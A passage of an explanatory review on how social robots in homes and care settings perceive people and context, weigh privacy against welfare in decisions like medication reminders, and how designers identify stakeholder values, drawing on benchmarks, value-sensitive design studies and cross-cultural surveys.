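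A robot often can't see a person's face. *HUMEMBR* (2026), which is about a robot that learns people's routines, notes that a moving robot may see people from the side or from behind, and adds a second recogniser that works from the body. Clothing and posture change how people look, and household noise degrades their voices, according to *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026). The system it describes combines sight, sound and what a person says, so that one source can make up for another. Recognition can also be less robust if the robot hasn't first seen the person at several distances, as *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) reports. It would be reasonable to ask Anna to do this preparation, but odd to ask her visitors.

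A robot that relies on what people say about themselves does no better. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) describes a café deployment in which the identifiers customers gave were unusable in 60% of repeat orders, and six of the fifteen returning customers gave different names on different visits. The robot couldn't recognise even its most frequent customer. Forgetting how someone takes their coffee is a nuisance, but a home robot that matches a visitor to the wrong record could reveal someone else's private information.

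Roles are even harder for a robot to recognize, because camera images alone can't establish that a woman is the district nurse. A uniform is some evidence, but the reliable method is for Anna or the care service to tell the robot the nurse's role, and to update it when she changes jobs.

### Relationships

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether AI models can recognize relationships. It asked 26 models and several panels of human raters to watch 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people and say which pairs were strangers. Half the pairs already knew each other, and all were playing the same ice-breaker game, so the topic didn't reveal the answer. On video with sound, the average person was right 60.9% of the time and the best model 66.7%. A majority vote of the human raters was right 71.9% of the time, but with so few pairs, the difference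 between the vote and the best model could be due to chance. Only three models did reliably better than guessing.

The model's most common mistake was to take people who knew each other for strangers. It recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the human vote was fairly even across the two groups. This bias could do much more harm in a home than in a test with equal numbers of both. Suppose nine out of ten people who visit Anna already know her, and the model makes errors at the same rates. It would then be right only 47% of the time, and only about 15% of the visitors it took for strangers would be strangers. Girard and colleagues point out that this bias can be corrected if one knows how common strangers are, which Anna's family could tell the robot. Treating a friend as a stranger is the safer error for privacy, but it would cause Anna to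 miss reminders.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't be enough for the case of the father's visitors, because the "familiar" pairs include relatives, friends and colleagues, so the sister and the manager would both count as familiar. A robot needs to know the kind of relationship and what each person already knows. Models also have difficulty identifying the kind of relationship. *SIV-Bench* (2025), a test of social understanding in videos, describes this as a bottleneck and reports that models rely on stereotyped settings, for instance by taking two people in a classroom for teacher and student. The robot can't tell from the sister's face or voice what she already knows about the therapist, so someone has to tell it.

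### Activities and goals

A robot can see much of what people are doing, but it has to infer their goals. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on scenes that a robot filmed while moving through crowds on a university campus. At least five people per scene and several vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, answered 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving and how they were interacting with the robot. Each answer's score was the share of human answers it matched. People often disagreed, so even always giving the most popular human answer scored only 0.74. The best VLM scored 0.62, slightly above the average person at 0.60 and slightly below a set of hand-written rules at 0.64.

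The rules used data on the pedestrians' positions, so for this task accurate sensing and simple geometry worked as well as a large model. Better models have since appeared, and the ranking may have changed. Another experiment by Munje and colleagues is of more lasting interest. When they gave the models extra information about the scene, the models' choices of where the robot should go next came closer to those of human operators. This directly supports the claim that understanding a situation helps a robot to choose, at least when it is choosing which way to move.

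Indoors, a social robot has to recognise subtler goals. The examples in *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026) include a person waiting for their turn to talk to the robot and another in a rush to talk to it. Both may be standing still and looking at the robot. Performance also tends to fall outside the laboratory. *Social 3D Scene Graphs* (2025), which maps what people in a room are doing and which objects they are using, reports consistently lower scores in real rooms than in simulated ones, partly because of sensor noise.

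### Place, time, history and culture

A robot can locate itself on a map, and its owner only has to name the rooms once, but the robot takes longer to learn how each place should affect its behaviour. Bob Hofstede, a Dutch researcher, observed older people with robots at home and in residential care. He found that a talking care assistant can work well in a private home, but that background noise often drowns it out in a busy care home (ICT&health, 2026). A cuddly robot that responds with movements and little noises holds people's attention more easily there. Turning up the talking robot's volume would make it audible, but everyone in the lounge would also hear its reminders.

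A robot can read the time from a clock, but it needs information from a pharmacist or a prescription to know how much the time matters, such as whether Anna's pill can wait from four o'clock until six.

A robot can learn part of a situation's history by recording what it sees. The robot in *HUMEMBR* takes two pictures a second and keeps the ones that differ enough from the last one it kept, to build up a memory of who does what and when. This memory is useful only if the robot attaches it to the right person, which was the difficulty in the café. It also covers only what happened in front of the robot, so it would not include the sister finding the father his therapist, which happened elsewhere, possibly years before he bought the robot.

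Culture is the hardest fact for a robot to sense. A program could guess it from a person's skin, clothes or accent, but that would be stereotyping, and the guess would be wrong for anyone who has left their family's customs behind. Hofstede thinks robots should take more account of cultural background, dialect and daily routine, but his own successes were modest and relied on information he entered by hand. For example, he delighted an Ajax supporter by typing a reminder about that evening's Champions League match into the supporter's robot. Culture can also affect a robot's other inferences. Girard and colleagues used only raters in the United States and warn that signs of familiarity may differ elsewhere.

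### What a situation means to someone

A robot can have all these facts right and still miss what the situation is like for the person in it. *Towards Social Situation Awareness in Support Agents* (2021) proposes that software describe situations as people do, by attributing traits to them. It uses eight dimensions from psychology, known by their initials as DIAMONDS: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. Dinner with a friend is high on positivity and sociality, while a meeting with a difficult colleague is high on duty and adversity.

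Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021), in *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, tested whether such descriptions help a digital assistant predict which meetings matter to its user. The 278 participants each named five people they knew and imagined eight meetings, each with one of those people. They rated each meeting on the eight dimensions and gave it a priority from 1 to 7. A model that predicted priority from the dimension ratings was off by 0.98 points on average. An earlier model that used plain facts, such as the other person's role and how long the two had known each other, was off by 1.35.

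A working assistant can't ask for eight ratings before every meeting, so Kola and colleagues had software predict the ratings from the plain facts, then use them to predict the priority. The average error rose from 0.98 with people's own ratings to 1.37, about the same as with the plain facts alone. This is unsurprising, because ratings computed from the facts contain no information that the facts lacked. People's own ratings added information about how the meeting felt to them. Those ratings may also have worked better partly because the same person gave the ratings and the priority in one sitting.

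The psychological layer may still be useful for explanation, since a user can assess and dispute a reason like "this meeting involves more duty". For discretion, a robot would most need to predict adversity and deception, as when a manager drops by and casually asks how the father has been. But the software's predictions of those two dimensions were not significantly better than giving every meeting the average rating.

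### How sure does the robot have to be?

Since most of this knowledge is uncertain, the robot has to act on probabilities. Take Anna's ordinary pill, with equal weights on welfare and privacy. Speaking aloud scores 0.45 if she is alone and 0.05 if the neighbour is there, while waiting scores 0.15 either way. If p is the probability that the neighbour is there, the expected scores are:

speaking = (1 − p) × 0.45 + p × 0.05 = 0.45 − 0.4p

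waiting = 0.15

The two are equal when p is 0.75, so the robot speaks until it is 75% sure that Anna has company. Many people would find that reckless. The threshold is so high because, in the score, the benefit of a prompt reminder can offset the risk of embarrassment. A privacy rule doesn't allow that trade-off. For example, the designers could forbid speech whenever the chance that Anna has company exceeds 10%, however useful the reminder would be.

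The designers can't easily get the same caution by changing the numbers. Raising the harm to privacy from −0.8 to the maximum of −1 lowers the switching point only from 0.75 to 0.60. Cutting the weight on welfare from 0.5 to about 0.12 lowers it to 0.10, but then the robot also keeps quiet in front of the neighbour when the pill is urgent. A rule with an exception for emergencies more directly expresses what the designers want.

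The robot can estimate the probability that the neighbour is there from how often the neighbour visits and how accurate its sensor is. Suppose the neighbour visits on one afternoon in five, and the sensor detects a visitor 80% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of the afternoons when Anna is alone. After an alarm, the chance that the neighbour is there is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%. Without an alarm, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%. If the robot may speak only when this chance is below 10%, it can speak when there is no alarm. With a 1% limit it could never speak, so a limit that strict would require a more accurate sensor.

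The robot could also ask whether the neighbour is there. It would then speak if Anna was alone and wait if she wasn't, for an expected score of 0.45 − 0.3p. Compared with guessing, a true answer adds 0.1p when p is below 0.75 and 0.3 × (1 − p) when it is above. The gain peaks at 0.075 when p is 0.75, where speaking and waiting have equal expected scores. If Anna's irritation at being asked lowers the score by 0.03, asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.3 and 0.9. When the pill is urgent, the robot speaks whether or not the neighbour is there, so it has no reason to ask.

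The arithmetic leaves out some practical conditions for asking a question. The question mustn't reveal the secret, so "Is anyone with you?" is acceptable and "May I mention your tablets?" isn't. The person asked must know the answer and have no reason to lie, which makes Anna a better source than the man at the door who says he is her nephew. Facts that stay the same for years, such as who her daughter is, are worth asking about once, when the family sets up the robot.

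People also differ in what bothers them about a clumsy exchange. In *Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, Tewari and Lindgren (2022) showed 20 adults recordings of health conversations between a person and a small humanoid robot. Something went wrong in each conversation, for example because the robot lacked knowledge or the two had conflicting intentions. Older and middle-aged viewers cared most about empathy and social norms, while younger ones commented on gaze, response time and the length of what the robot said. A single penalty of 0.03 for asking a question is therefore unlikely to suit everyone.

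### Watching in order to be discreet

Most ways of reducing the robot's uncertainty require it to collect more data. To avoid revealing to a neighbour that Anna takes a pill, it has to monitor the room, and a record of who visits her and when may be more sensitive than the pill itself. The robot also collects data about people who did not buy it. It must store a description of the neighbour's face to recognise her, and it must analyse a stranger's face even to establish that he is a stranger. *RoboCafé in the Open* acknowledges that stronger identification raises questions of privacy and consent, but deliberately leaves them outside its scope.

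The score gives a rough upper limit on the benefit of this watching. If the neighbour is there one afternoon in five, a robot that always spoke would average 0.37 per reminder, and one that always knew who was there would average 0.39, a gain of 0.02. At equal weights, a camera that harmed Anna's privacy by more than 0.04 per reminder would do more harm than good, and it would also be running when no pill was due. A robot that sensed nothing and sent every reminder to her wristband would average 0.34 without ever announcing anything to the room. Other tasks may justify more sensing, particularly if Anna is likely to fall, but each needs its own calculation.

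One way engineers can reduce the harm is to process the data on the robot, so that no pictures leave the house. *Social 3D Scene Graphs* tests a smaller model that runs locally as an alternative to GPT-5. Local models can be weaker. The one in Munje and colleagues' test scored 0.46, against 0.62 for the best remote model, though both are now old. Local processing keeps data from the manufacturer, but it doesn't protect Anna's privacy from her own family, because her son may still be able to ask the robot who came to see her on Tuesday.

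Another approach is to sense less detail. A sensor that counts people can detect that Anna has company without identifying anyone, which is enough for the robot to hold back an ordinary reminder. But it can't distinguish her sister from her manager. Reducing the data can also remove information the robot needs. In Girard and colleagues' test, neither people nor models could reliably pick out strangers from a written transcript, though the shared topic made that version hard by design. The best models scored 66.7% both with picture and sound and with sound alone. On that evidence, a robot could judge familiarity without a camera, but it would have to listen to people's conversations, which some of them would mind more than being filmed.

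The robot could also delete its recordings each night and keep only conclusions, such as "the neighbour knows about the pills". But the conclusion is the sensitive part, and without the recording nobody can check whether it is true. If the robot deletes the conclusion as well, it will treat the neighbour as an outsider every week. *HUMEMBR* discards most of its pictures to save storage, but it discards those in which little has changed, so the rest still record the moments when something happened. Deletion also conflicts with accountability. If Anna asks on Friday why the robot spoke in front of her neighbour on Tuesday, it can give a truthful answer only if it has kept some record of who it thought was in the room.

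## How do designers find out which values are at stake in a setting?

Before a robot meets anyone, its designers have to decide what it will record, say and delete, so they need a way to find out which values matter where it will work. They can read what others have written about similar robots, consult ethicists, question the people who will live or work with the robot, or study what those people have already said. Abbo and colleagues read the literature and consulted ethicists, then turned the results into a design tool for human-robot interaction researchers.

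### What the literature contains

The search covered English-language papers from 2006, when the field's main conference began, to the end of 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain "social", "robot", a word for values or ethics, and a word for schools, care or homes. Four databases returned 2,079 records, and removing duplicates and false matches left 734. Two reviewers divided these and cut them to 57 by reading titles and abstracts. They couldn't obtain five, and kept 43 of the other 52 after reading them in full.

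The reviewers copied out 235 passages from these papers and gave each one a label, which they call a topic. For example, "companionship" covers a robot that comforts a lonely man, and "social substitute" covers one that leads him to see less of his friends. The reviewers then grouped the 24 topics into nine themes, which they call values: autonomy, connectedness, empowerment, equality, honour, kindness, privacy, truth and welfare.

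This method can only find concerns that researchers thought worth publishing. Of the 43 papers, 24 are about healthcare, five are about education, and only one is mainly about the home. Eighteen contain no empirical study, so they give their authors' arguments and no evidence of what users did or said. All the authors worked in North America or Western Europe, and most of the empirical studies took place there, though some data came from Brazil and China. The review's coverage also ends before most research on robots that run on large language models, although Abbo and colleagues published the journal version in 2026.

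### What the experts changed

Abbo and colleagues next invited 14 European experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology, and report that six took part in two online focus groups. They place P1, P2 and P4 in one group and P5 and P6 in the other, but don't place P3 in either. The total of six is probably right, because the appendix quotes P3 in all three activities and credits him with one of the main changes to the list. The paper doesn't show which group he joined.

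Each session lasted about two hours. The experts read four short stories about robots in elder care, autism therapy, a school and a home, and wrote down the values they noticed. The researchers had drafted the stories with ChatGPT and removed any mention of moral values. The experts then criticised the nine values from the literature and discussed how values relate to context.

P3 proposed replacing equality with equity. Equality means treating everyone the same, while equity means treating people differently according to their circumstances so that everyone is served equally well. A robot that speaks to every resident at the same volume treats them equally, but a resident who is hard of hearing hears less of what it says.

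P1, P4 and P5 agreed that dignity should replace honour. The paper gives little of their reasoning, but dignity does fit better. Honour often depends on how others see a person, whereas dignity, as Abbo and colleagues define it, concerns the respect owed to all humans and a person's image of themselves. An old man washed by a robot may feel humiliated even if nobody thinks less of him.

The experts also separated agency from autonomy. The original list grouped a user's independence from other people with their emotional attachment to the robot. P4 objected that independence from others isn't the same as autonomy, which he defined as the capacity to decide independently and rationally. P1 suggested using "agency" for having options and being able to act on them. In the final list, agency covers physical freedom, which a robot supports when it helps a woman out of her chair. Autonomy covers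 freedom of thought, which a robot undermines if it nudges her towards its maker's products. This split is cruder than P1's suggestion because many options that matter to people, such as choosing a doctor, aren't physical.

These changes broke up some of the other values. Empowerment disappeared, and its topics moved to agency, autonomy and privacy. Truth disappeared too, and its topics of accountability and openness about monitoring moved to equity and privacy respectively. P4 wanted kindness removed because they thought it was a virtue rather than a value, but Abbo and colleagues kept its topics and renamed the value "virtue". The final list has 26 topics under eight values.

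| Value | Topics that describe a benefit or safeguard | Topics that describe a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Independence, control | Dependence |
| Connectedness | Companionship, social enabler | Social substitute |
| Privacy | Access to one's data, transparency | Recording bystanders without consent, intrusion on intimacy, profiling |
| Autonomy | None | Attachment, manipulation |
| Equity | Fairness, accountability | Bias, exclusion |
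| Dignity | Disclosing that the robot is a machine | Tricking, degradation |
| Virtue | Mentor | Corruptor |
| Welfare | Education, being nonjudgmental, safety, wellbeing | None |

The number of topics under a value doesn't measure its importance. Privacy has the most, perhaps because researchers find it easier to divide up than a value like virtue. Empty cells can also mislead. The list has no risks under welfare because the papers state safety as a requirement ("the robot must not harm the users") rather than as a danger. Abbo and colleagues suggest that people may not yet consider social robots capable enough to be dangerous, and they expect this to change. Until it does, a team using the list has to add risks to welfare, such as a robot reminding someone to take the wrong pill.

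The privacy topics mostly concern the data a robot collects, and none directly covers what it says to other people. The closest is access, which includes sharing data with people the user has chosen. A team could therefore work through all 26 topics without asking what the robot should tell a visitor about the father's therapist.

The eight values don't reflect all of the experts' requests. P3 wanted care to be separate from welfare. P1 wanted to include security and power, and by power he meant who makes the decisions, for instance if one corporation controlled all the robots. The final list includes security only as data protection, within profiling. Abbo and colleagues say their analysis reached saturation, the point at which more data would add nothing new. That is hard to accept after two sessions, especially since the list omits values the participants asked for.

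*Gathering expert opinions for social robots' ethical, legal, and societal concerns* (Fosch Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2020) reports on four international workshops with another group of experts. According to Abbo and colleagues' summary, these experts identified five areas of concern: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, autonomy and agency, employment, and the replacement of human interaction. Employment is missing from the eight values, probably because Abbo and colleagues start from what happens between a user and a robot, and a nurse who loses her job to a robot may never have interacted with it.

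### Eight questions about one care home

In the last hour of each session, the experts discussed eight groups of questions about context. Abbo and colleagues based these questions on Contextual Design, a method that starts from close study of how people use a product. One of the four stories shows how the questions work. Kim is 75 and lives in a care centre because her son John can't look after her full-time. She has had a robot called Lily for nearly ten years. Lily reminds her to take her medicine, helps her dress, leads her exercises, chats with her and sets up video calls with her family. It also tracks Kim's vital signs and sends them to her healthcare providers.

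The answers in the table come from that story. The last column draws on the experts' remarks about Kim and the links they made between questions and values, using the value names from the final list.

| Question | Answer for Kim and Lily | Values it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the users and robots, and what are their roles? | An old woman who may not understand the technology; a robot that is both companion and health monitor | Privacy (can she really consent?), autonomy |
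| What are the users' goals? | To manage daily tasks and feel less lonely | Agency, connectedness |
| Where do they use the robot? | In the centre where Kim lives | Privacy, welfare (moving around safely) |
| When, and for how long? | Every day for almost ten years | Connectedness, autonomy (attachment) |
| Why do they use it? | John can't give full-time care, and Kim needs health support | Welfare, privacy (being open about the purpose) |
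| How do they use it? | Sensors send her vital signs to clinicians in real time | Privacy, welfare |
| What is the social and cultural setting? | Her family calls by video; the story doesn't mention her culture | Connectedness, dignity |
| What are the constraints? | Her abilities are declining, and she may be easy to mislead | Equity, dignity (tricking) |

Asking how Kim uses Lily reveals a conflict. Live monitoring lets clinicians respond quickly to an irregular heartbeat, but P1 wondered whether Kim's insurance company could get the data. He also suggested that if Kim knows someone may always be watching, she might start behaving the way she thinks the watchers would like.

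The length of use matters because it can turn a benefit into a harm. Lily helps Kim stay in touch with her family, but P1 warned that over the years the family might check on Kim less, knowing she has company. If Lily were on loan for six weeks after a hip operation, the team could worry much less about this and more about falls.

Some answers also show what the team doesn't know. The story leaves out Kim's culture, although people from different cultures may feel differently about a machine dressing them. It also omits the other residents, who presumably pass in front of Lily's sensors. The "who" question is about "users and robots", so a team could answer it fully and still overlook these residents. P6 said designers should ask whether they have included the right people, particularly those at risk.

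The questions make people think, but they don't determine which values a team will find. The experts acknowledged that every piece of contextual information could relate to various values, and they discussed the connections they considered most relevant. The session couldn't show that context matters either, because the moderators had asked the experts to describe how context and values are related. The questions also don't settle how to choose between values. P5 stressed that designers must rank values according to the circumstances, but the table doesn't show whether an early warning about Kim's heart justifies constant monitoring.

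Two teams could therefore study the same setting and identify different values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) gives an idea of how often this might happen. Twelve people read short Russian texts about situations and chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten basic values (the older version of his list) in each. Two people judged each of 1,000 texts, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time. They would agree on about 10% of the texts by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.58. Having to choose one value exaggerates the disagreement, since a design team can list several.

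The same data suggest that a second reader helps. Two AI models had agreed on a label for each text beforehand. A single human judgement matched that label 78.1% of the time, but at least one of the two readers matched it for 95.0% of the texts. The models' label isn't necessarily correct, but two people working separately are more likely than one to notice a value worth considering.

### The trial of the HRI Value Compass

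Abbo and colleagues turned the questions and the list into a web tool called the HRI Value Compass, which also has a paper version. Users first answer as many of the eight groups of questions as they like. They then go through the topics, each of which has a description, further questions and links to the relevant papers. One question under independence, for example, is whether the robot improves the user's ability to do things without human help. Finally, users review everything they have written.

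In the pilot study, HRI researchers applied the tool to two of the four stories. Of the 46 people recruited through professional contacts, 20 finished, taking 70 minutes on average. Ten of the 20 were bachelor's or master's students.

The participants' ratings of the tool were mixed. It scored 68.38 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, which is about average for digital tools. The overall workload was 48.17 out of 100, but that figure averages six scales, including physical demand (20.00), which is naturally low for a web form. Mental demand was 69.75 and effort 61.75. On a five-point scale, the participants gave 4.05 to the statement that the tool helped them find values they wouldn't otherwise have thought of, but only 2.90, just below the midpoint, to the statement that they would use it in their own future studies. Several found it long and repetitive.

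Abbo and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the pilot demonstrated the tool's effectiveness. The pilot had no comparison group, so the 4.05 score rests on people's guesses about what they would have missed without the tool. There is also no reported check of whether the values they found were the right ones. The 26 people who dropped out may have liked the tool less than those who stayed, and Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through their own contacts may have produced more favorable ratings.

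The pilot also can't show whether thinking about context helped. Everyone received both the contextual questions and the list of 26 topics, and the list alone could have prompted participants to think of a topic such as manipulation. The stories supplied the facts, so participants didn't have to find out anything about a real setting. No one built a robot from the results, so the study offers no evidence that a robot behaves better when its designers have used the tool.

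### Asking the people concerned

The focus groups included no residents, pupils, parents or carers, and the tool was not intended for them to use. Abbo and colleagues accept that such people might see things differently from the experts. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others first developed for information technology, gives these people a much larger role. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) describes its three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats as its design develops. In a conceptual investigation, the team identifies the stakeholders (everyone the technology affects) and defines the values and possible trade-offs. In an empirical investigation, it studies how those people understand and experience their situation. In a technical investigation, it examines how particular features support or obstruct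 the values.

In the conceptual work for Lily, the team would add the other residents and the care staff to the list of people who matter. They might then learn from interviews that Kim is happy for her nurse to see her heart rate but doesn't want John to. They could use a values hierarchy to turn this into a requirement. The hierarchy connects a value (privacy) to a norm (only people Kim has chosen may see her health data), and the norm to a feature (a list of recipients that Kim can change herself).

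Friedman and David Hendry list 14 methods for such work, including interviews, field trials and stories about a technology's long-term effects, like the one about Kim. But Umbrello and colleagues report a common criticism that value sensitive design doesn't commit to an ethical theory and so can't clearly separate moral values from what stakeholders merely prefer. If John wants a daily report on everything his mother does, designers can learn this from an interview, but the interview won't settle whether he is entitled to the report. A fixed list of values, by contrast, is often too general to settle a particular case.

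The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe tries to fill this gap with an account of what good care is. Her care-centred version of the method uses four values from the care theorist Joan Tronto. The caregiver should notice what the other person needs (attentiveness), take on the task of meeting those needs (responsibility) and do it well (competence), and the person receiving care should be able to guide it (responsiveness). Designers describe the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then examine how the four values appear in the practice with and without the robot.

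Getting Kim dressed shows why the comparison is useful. An aide who helps her into a blouse may notice a new bruise or hear that she slept badly. If Lily takes over and only handles the blouse, Kim still gets dressed, but she loses some of that attention. A designer who thought of the task as "dressing" would probably miss this loss, because that description doesn't include noticing a bruise.

Umbrello and colleagues object that the four values leave out others that matter once AI is involved, such as privacy. They propose drawing values from three sources instead. The first is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which they use as the social goods the robot should promote. The second is four principles from a European Commission expert group (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), which they treat as limits on acceptable designs. The third is the particular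 context, especially its stakeholders, which should supply the remaining values.

They apply this scheme to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that recommends exercises to older people at home and checks how they do them. The UN goals point to health and affordable care, and the European principles raise concerns such as who can see the user's medical data. They suggest that emotional attachment may be one of the values specific to this context, and that designers could use discussion cards to explore what stakeholders think. Their analysis is conceptual, so they offer only suggestions for this last part of the scheme, which depends most on asking people.

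That matters because scholars disagree about attachment. Abbo and colleagues treat excessive attachment to a robot as always undesirable, and list attachment only as a threat to autonomy. Umbrello and colleagues connect attachment with trust, and think a responsive robot could build a bond with the person it cares for. Older people who have lived with such a robot could tell designers things about attachment that neither group can work out from theory.

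Umbrello and colleagues also argue that privacy and safety may deserve priority over human contact and trust in a home, because caregivers and patients there already trust each other. Such trust may exist for a man whose daughter lives with him. It seems much less likely for someone who lives alone and whose exercise instructor was her only regular visitor until the robot arrived. "Home" is too broad a description of the context to support the ranking.

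*Towards a Wave Approach for Value Sensitive Design in Social Robotics* (Schmiedel, Zhong and Eyssel, 2023) gives context the most explicit role. The process it describes begins with an empirical study of where people will use the robot and whom it will affect. The team then reads the literature, asks stakeholders which values matter most to them, and tries to resolve conflicts before building anything. On a hospital ward, for example, patients may care most about compassion and staff about efficiency.

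After building the robot, the team tests it with the same stakeholder groups. If the test goes badly, the team has to work out whether it chose the wrong values, turned the right values into the wrong requirements, or implemented the right requirements badly. Suppose Kim dislikes Lily's medicine reminders. She may not want them at all or may want them only in private, or Lily's volume control may be faulty. Schmiedel and colleagues describe the approach as still rather theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that it finds values that a simpler process would miss.

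### The designers' own values

Designers bring their own values, and a robot may embody some of them before anyone studies the setting. Schmiedel and colleagues give the example of Pepper, a humanoid whose manufacturer wanted it to be safe, affordable and pleasant to look at. It therefore has rounded edges, few technical components and large manga-like eyes. The residents of a care home that buys Pepper might not have chosen those eyes. P2 raised a similar concern that Lily's expressive eyes and gentle voice might mislead Kim.

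Cheon and Su (2016), in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, looked for such values in interviews with 27 robotics pioneers who had worked on humanoids. The interviews came from an oral history project with more than 90 roboticists. The main finding was that the interviewees said little about values or ethics. Safety was by far their most common concern, and many took it to mean that the robot shouldn't physically hurt its user. They also mentioned reliability, transparency and human dignity.

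Their careers may partly explain this. Seventeen of the 27 had entered robotics by chance or by gradually extending earlier research, and most had trained as engineers. Many valued humanoids as a way to test theories about human movement or intelligence. Someone with this background might carefully check that Lily can't pinch Kim's arm in a sleeve but never ask whether Kim minds a machine dressing her.

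Cheon and Su acknowledge that the interviewers were recording the history of a field, and that such accounts may leave out personal motives. They see the interviewees' seniority as an advantage, since experienced roboticists may take a broader view and influence how their students design robots. Younger researchers may think differently. Cheon and Su recommend that designers hold workshops with people they wouldn't normally consult, such as children and lawyers. One roboticist noticed that adults try to show they are better than a robot, while children find out what it can't do and adapt their play accordingly.

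### General and context-specific values compared

The most direct test of whether context helps designers identify values comes from outside robotics. In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) studied a method for finding context-specific values, which are those that matter in a particular area of life. The method needs a collection of texts in which people express what they care about. Language-processing software guides human annotators through the texts as they gradually build a list of values. *Axies* describes how this makes an abstract task more structured.

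In a study by Liscio and colleagues, six annotators drew up value lists for two topics, Covid-19 measures and sustainable energy, and two policy experts and 52 crowd workers evaluated the lists. The study found that the values were specific to their context, consistent across annotators and understandable to ordinary users. The 20 Covid-19 values had an average clarity rating of 4.41 out of 5. Judges also rated those values as much more specific to Covid-19 than to energy, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.88. For a randomly chosen pair of ratings, one for each topic, the chance that the Covid-19 rating was higher exceeded the chance that it was lower by 88 percentage points.

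The two groups of annotators produced consistent but not identical lists. Both included autonomy among the Covid-19 values, but one also listed feasibility and the nuclear family, while the other listed conformity and the acceptance of misbehaviour. A robot designer who used only one of these lists would miss values on the other.

A follow-up, *What values should an agent align with?* (2022), compared context-specific values with general ones such as Schwartz's. The extended research involved 80 participants in three experiments, according to *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*. Liscio and colleagues found that their method produced values that were more context-specific than general values and more suitable for annotation (marking which values a text expresses). They also found that the results didn't depend on who applied the method.

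The finding about specificity is roughly what one would expect, since the method builds its list from texts about the topic. The finding about annotation is more informative, because it suggests that people can use the specific values better in a practical task. A designer reading interviews with care-home residents has a similar task, and would probably recognise "not being seen undressed by strangers" in what Kim says more easily than "conservation" or even "privacy".

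Still, the experiments compared lists of values, and none tested whether a team given information about a setting finds more of the values that matter there than a team without it. They also don't show how much the software contributed and how much the people did, and Liscio and colleagues leave a comparison with a fully manual method to future work. Software support could be valuable, since *A Collaborative Platform for Identifying Context-Specific Values* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as complex and cognitively demanding, much as the users of the HRI Value Compass found.

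The method would also be harder to use in a care home. Thousands of people have written about Covid-19 measures, but few have written about robots like Lily. A team could collect complaints, interviews and minutes of residents' meetings, but these would include less from residents who can no longer write or speak easily, and those residents may depend on the robot most.

Interviewers must also separate what people want from what they think others expect of them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values for language models, describes a procedure that could help. Participants fill in general questionnaires about their values once. They then consider particular questions, choose and rank the values that matter for each, and add any that are missing from the list. The procedure separates their own view from the view they believe their community holds.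 For example, Kim might say that people of her generation consider it shameful to let a machine help with washing, but that she would much rather have Lily do it than a stranger.

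## What do people judge right in a given situation, and how much do they differ?

Lily's designers could learn from interviews that Kim values both her safety and her privacy. They would still need to know what Kim, her family and her carers think Lily should do when it can't protect both. Researchers usually study such questions by describing a situation, listing a few actions and asking people to rate them. This makes it easy to compare many situations, but it measures opinions about an imagined robot, and the action people rate highest may not be the right one.

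### The same actions in different situations

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of domestic robots’ normative behavior across cultures*, surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China. They started from ten norms for a domestic robot. The robot should keep people safe, consider their feelings, protect their privacy, secure sensitive information, work efficiently, obey social rules, follow its owner's commands, accommodate what people do, tell the truth and serve its owner's interests. Each participant read 15 scenarios, most of which put some of these norms in conflict, and rated two or three possible actions for each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

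The survey tests the role of context directly by keeping the robot's possible actions the same while changing details of the situation. In one scenario, the robot overhears a conversation at a dinner party and works out that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient. It can interrupt and tell everyone, tell only its owner, or do nothing. Each participant read one of eight versions, which varied the severity of the allergy (slight or severe), the guests (friends or family), and who was serving the dish (the owner or the robot). The options did not include telling the guest quietly, which many people would probably have preferred.

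Some details clearly changed people's ratings. Participants were more willing to let the robot walk in on someone in the bathroom during a fire than when a pipe had burst. American participants supported telling the truth about an accident more when the robot's owner wasn't responsible (4.70) than when the owner was (3.99). Other preferences hardly depended on the details. Participants wanted the robot to move aside for anyone walking towards it on the wrong side of a hallway, although they objected more to it keeping to its own side if the person was elderly or disabled.

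Li and colleagues report results for the six of the 15 scenarios that they judged most informative. The table gives the average ratings they break down by country.

| Situation | Robot's action | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right, as the rule requires | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Move aside to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Request for an opinion on an outfit | Judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
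| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Guest who may be allergic | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| Grocery order without payment details | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

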